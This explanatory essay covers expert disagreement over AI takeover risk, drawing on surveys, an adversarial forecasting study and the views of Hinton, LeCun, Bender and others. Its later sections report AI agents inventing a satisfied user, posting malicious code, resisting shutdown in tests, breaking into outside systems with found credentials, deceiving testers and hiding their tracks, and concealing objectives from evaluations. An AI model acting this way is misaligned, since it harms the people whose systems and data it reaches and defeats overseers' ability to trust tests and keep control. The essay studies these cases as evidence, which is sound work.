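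Hinton told the same audience that for most of his career he had assumed neural networks more intelligent than people would be a good thing. He now thinks superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He compared the task to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. Hinton has been badly wrong about timing before, when he said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but his comparison depends on the more intelligent party having aims of its own, not on when it arrives. LeCun, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has long disputed that it would have such aims. He argues that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate and that engineers can build limits into the systems they design.

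Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society but expect the pace to depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on progress in the models. They want many kinds of defense and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand shocks. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared AI with electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as something like a separate species.

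Kapoor and colleagues' argument has held up well so far for the economy, where forecasters were right to expect no large effects yet. It is less reassuring about a takeover, because AI companies have handed over more work to AI than any other organizations have. A model that escaped control inside one of these companies would not depend on hospitals and banks changing their procedures. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that the model would still need money, equipment and cooperation from people outside, and that well-prepared institutions could refuse to provide these.

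The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest see the danger in the harm AI does now and in companies that exaggerate what they are selling. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and his colleagues coined it for a 1955 grant proposal, partly to appeal to a funder, and she thinks putting chess programs, protein models and chatbots under one name is still a sales pitch. In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"* (2026), Bender and Muldowney criticize the systems, the companies behind them and governments in thrall to those companies. In 2025, Guest and her colleagues urged universities to resist the industry's marketing.

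Bender may well be right about the name, but the name doesn't affect whether people can stop a particular agent that has broken into a server.

### Doubting the models and fearing them

Bender and Gebru's best-known paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), began with a worry about risk. Gebru, who worked on AI ethics at Google, saw people there pushing for a bigger model because OpenAI's was bigger. Bender told Quanta Magazine that Gebru asked her whether anyone had written about the possible downsides.

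A stochastic parrot is a system that strings words together according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning. The phrase became famous, but most of the paper is about the costs of making such systems ever larger:

- Training them takes a great deal of energy and money, and the people whom climate change hurts most are among the least likely to benefit.
- Text from the internet overrepresents the people who post the most, and a model trained on it repeats their prejudices. The collections are also too large for anyone to document properly.
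- Researchers who chase benchmark scores with bigger models have less time for work on how language conveys meaning.
- Readers instinctively look for a mind behind fluent text, so they may trust it when they shouldn't. Extremists could use a model to fill a forum with propaganda that seems to come from many people.

Bender, Gebru and their co-authors advised developers to weigh these costs before building a model and to choose and document their data carefully. They doubted that language models understood anything, but they took the harm seriously, and their point about propaganda depends on the models imitating people well. However, their account gives no reason to expect a system to deceive someone to finish a task, so a reader who relied on it would have been poorly prepared for the agent that invented a satisfied user.

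The paper split the field. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India thought it raised points the field should consider, but she disliked how the whole community lined up for and against it, and she left Twitter because of the fighting. Julie Kallini, then an undergraduate at Princeton, saw professors she admired on opposite sides and didn't know which side to join. Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper. She said the company had fired her, and Google said she had resigned.

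Many other language researchers also doubted what scaling could achieve but worried about AI. In the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 17% thought scaling would solve practically any important problem in their field. So at least 19% of respondents, more than half of those who thought such a catastrophe plausible, did not share that view of scaling.

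The 36% is hard to interpret. Michael and colleagues think it understates how many respondents were seriously concerned, because some objected that nuclear war was too extreme a standard and said they would have agreed to something milder. Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions, since people choose the training data and the uses. But the question asked only whether the outcome was "plausible", so someone who put the chance at 2% could have agreed. Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) were more likely to agree than respondents as a whole.

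### What 111 experts believed

Severin Field ran a survey to find the reasons for such differences. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) answered. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

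| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
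| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers' answers look very different from everyone else's, but the survey included very few of them, about ten judging by Field's percentages. Their average ratings are all multiples of one seventh (1.86 is 13 ÷ 7, for example), so the ratings probably come from only seven people. Most had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

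Field found that beliefs fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could always turn them off, and that others exaggerated the risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and they wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe.

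The clusters overlap more than those labels suggest. Since 77% wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought the risks overstated, at least 20% must have believed both. The two views are consistent, just as an engineer may think people exaggerate the chance of a bridge collapsing and still want its designers to worry about it.

### Does unfamiliarity explain a lack of concern?

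Field also asked how well the experts knew certain ideas from safety research, including instrumental convergence, the theory that intelligent systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% said they knew it well or a fair amount, which the abstract misreports as the share who had heard of it. In the detailed results, 37% knew at least a little about the idea, and the other 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The share who had heard of it must therefore be above 37%.

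People who knew the idea better were less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The gap looks larger for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Of those familiar with it, 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

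Field suggests that skeptics may not know the arguments, which could explain the link between familiarity with AI safety and worry about AI. But people who are already worried may also be more likely to read about safety, or people may join a community through a job or fellowship and pick up both its vocabulary and its worries.

The survey can't show whether respondents learned the vocabulary or formed the belief first, but it shows that people can hold the belief without knowing the vocabulary. While 51% expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation, only 37% knew more than the name of the theory that predicts this, so at least 14% held the belief without that knowledge.

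A rough calculation can test the third explanation. The seven safety researchers averaged 1.29, so none of them agreed that people can always turn an AI off, because a single 4 would have raised the average to at least 1.43. About 26 respondents were familiar with scalable oversight, and 15% of them, or four people, agreed. If all seven safety researchers were among the 26, removing them leaves four out of 19, or 21%. Membership in the safety community would then explain about a quarter of the gap, and the rest would depend on those four people's answers.

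An experiment in the same survey came closer to testing the first explanation. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading.

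Concern rose slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance, and the different readings had similar effects. People found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Field thinks the small changes may reflect defensiveness and settled worldviews, but they may also reflect a weak test. Only 87 people continued past the readings, or about 22 per group, so the experiment could have detected only a large shift, perhaps half a point or more on the five-point scale. The reading also took less than five minutes, too short for almost anyone to learn a literature, so the result is little evidence of how skeptics would respond if they actually knew the arguments.

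### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were skeptics who thought this very unlikely, nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts. The other 11 were experts who were seriously concerned. Over eight weeks, the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

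| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

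Members of the concerned group changed their estimates more than the skeptics did, but not necessarily because of what the skeptics told them. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that each group could summarize the other's case well, so ignorance of the arguments can't explain the disagreement that remained. This is better evidence on the point than Field's experiment, though the institute had chosen the skeptics for their skepticism.

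The groups agreed on whether very capable AI would arrive this century, but disagreed about how long it would take to far exceed human ability, how often systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents when people arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which the skeptics thought were a poor way to predict the future.

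The gap matters less for policy than it appears to. Several skeptics considered even a 1% risk high, and many found their own forecasts worryingly large. The institute's definition of existential catastrophe also excluded much of what Christiano fears. If AI systems took over the world but left most people alive, he would count it as a takeover, but it would not necessarily meet the institute's definition.

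Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much in the 2022 tournament either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars looked back on working with their opponents on other scientific questions. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

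### What each side stands to lose

One reader of the institute's summary thought the two groups' stakes were unequal, because safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. That seems partly fair. The study's funding wasn't neutral either, since it came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long paid for work on AI risk and whose staff helped find the concerned participants. But superforecasters also have a reputation to protect, because they are known for being right when others get excited.

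Safety researchers also have theories to protect. Many of their early arguments, such as those in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), concerned a machine that pursues a single goal as effectively as it can. In the standard example, a machine told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips. Language models started out as imitators of human writing, with no obvious goal, and safety researchers have argued ever since about how much of the old theory still applies. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, that GPT-4's grasp of human values counted against earlier fears. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others replied that they had never expected a powerful AI to misunderstand human values; they had expected it not to care about them.

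That was not new, although it looks like an adjustment made to save the core. Another contributor to the forum had made the same point in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Lakatos would ask what the theory has predicted since. Some safety researchers revised it to focus on training, arguing that a system rewarded for high scores would learn to pursue them by means its developers never intended, including deception. The agent that posted malicious code bears out that prediction. Tests in which models have tried to avoid shutdown, which Anthropic listed in its IPO prospectus, also support it to some extent. The older version of the theory, in which a system pursues one fixed goal without limit, has had no comparable success.

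Academic machine learning researchers have their methods and standing at stake. If a few companies' models are about to become uncontrollable, smaller academic projects matter less, and governments may restrict the research that remains. In the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, 82% of academics thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of respondents in industry, though this difference doesn't show which group was biased.

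Other skeptics have invested in particular alternatives. LeCun announced in late 2025 that he was leaving Meta to found a company based on a rival approach, and that company will be worth more if language models stall. Bender's reputation rests partly on the claim that such models don't understand language, and she has called the turn to chatbots a dead end. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that their essay had become the most influential thing either had done. They renamed their newsletter after the essay, began turning it into a book and later named a research organization partly after the bottlenecks they expect to slow AI down. To their credit, they included a section in the guide on how hard it is to understand one worldview while committed to another.

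### The new established program

Scaling is now the established program, though its supporters were outsiders to academic NLP in 2020. AI companies have most of the money and computing power, and many of the jobs. Of the 19 researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed about the arrival of language models, seven listed a position at a company that builds or sells AI. They include Sam Bowman, who went to Anthropic, and Tal Linzen, who works part-time for Google.

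Linzen said it was confusing to pretend that a scientific conversation was going on when some participants had a stake in a company that might be worth $50 billion. Anthropic's computing commitments alone now come to $750 billion, far more than that, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

Researchers in an established program have a motive to be slow to see faults in their own methods. The hostile reactions to Yejin Choi's paper on multiplication errors may be an example. They don't prove a financial motive, since people can become attached to a technology without having a financial stake in it.

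AI companies can both gain and lose by describing their technology as powerful and dangerous. Claims of enormous power attract investors, which is why Bender and others suspect that warnings about superintelligence are advertising. But warnings of danger also invite regulation and lawsuits. Anthropic's prospectus has over 90 pages of risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In the prospectus, the company also acknowledges that its models may improve faster than it can develop safety measures. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

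A prospectus is weak evidence of what a company believes, because investors can sue over an omitted risk but seldom over too many disclosed ones. Still, a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a product is poor advertising for it. The admission about safety measures is the most telling part, because it shows that the program now depends on the assumption that safety work will keep up with scaling.

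### Why motives cannot settle it

Everyone in this dispute has something to lose, so a reader who dismissed interested parties would have to dismiss everyone. Interested parties are also often right. Physicists with large grants for conventional fusion had an interest in rejecting cold fusion, and they were right to reject it.

A motive makes someone's testimony weaker evidence, but it doesn't turn the testimony into evidence for the other side. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader gives a danger a 10% chance of being real. One expert would warn of it with 90% probability if it were real and 30% if it weren't. That expert's warning triples the odds from 1:9 to 1:3, which raises the reader's estimate to 25%. A second expert, whose income depends on the danger, would warn with 90% probability either way. That warning should leave the estimate at 10%, although people often reason as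 if it should lower it.

By the same logic, statements that go against a person's interests deserve extra weight. Hinton's warning casts doubt on the value of his life's work, but it has also made him one of the most famous critics of AI, so he now has interests on both sides.

The participants in the 2023 exchange looked for observations that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. The skeptics had not been persuaded by theory, but they said a real demonstration would raise their estimates. The concerned group said it would worry less if years went by without one. The institute still expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. To raise a forecast from 0.12% to 20%, a piece of evidence would have to be about 200 times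 as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, and few single observations are that informative. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes the exchange in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

The incidents of 2026 partly support concerns about loss of control. Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

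The absence of other goals offers limited reassurance, because instrumental convergence predicts that a system will do harmful things as steps toward whatever task it has. Breaking into a computer to finish an assignment fits that theory. The absence of attempts to evade oversight is better evidence against the theory, which predicts that a capable system will learn to evade oversight. However, the agent in the British test did deceive people and hide its tracks. Repeating both kinds of test on each new generation of models would show whether such behavior becomes rarer as developers work on it or more common as the models improve.

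The dispute with Kapoor and colleagues depends on different facts. If they are right that institutions set the pace, people should generally be able to detect a runaway agent, cut off its access and repair the damage, and should get faster with practice. If the time needed to regain control grows with each generation of models, Christiano's view becomes more likely. Companies could publish those times now. Bender and Gebru's concerns about biased data, wasted energy and misplaced trust need separate measurements, because those problems can exist whether or not people are close to losing control of AI systems.

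But good test results may become harder to trust. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives and behavior, and that it may become less able to measure how well they follow human intentions. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model would resist shutdown, and that harmless models always pass a test for this. If the test catches 80% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance to about 5%. If models learn to recognize the test and it catches only 20% of the dangerous ones, a pass lowers the chance only to about 17%. Both skeptics and worriers therefore need to know how often models can tell they are being tested.
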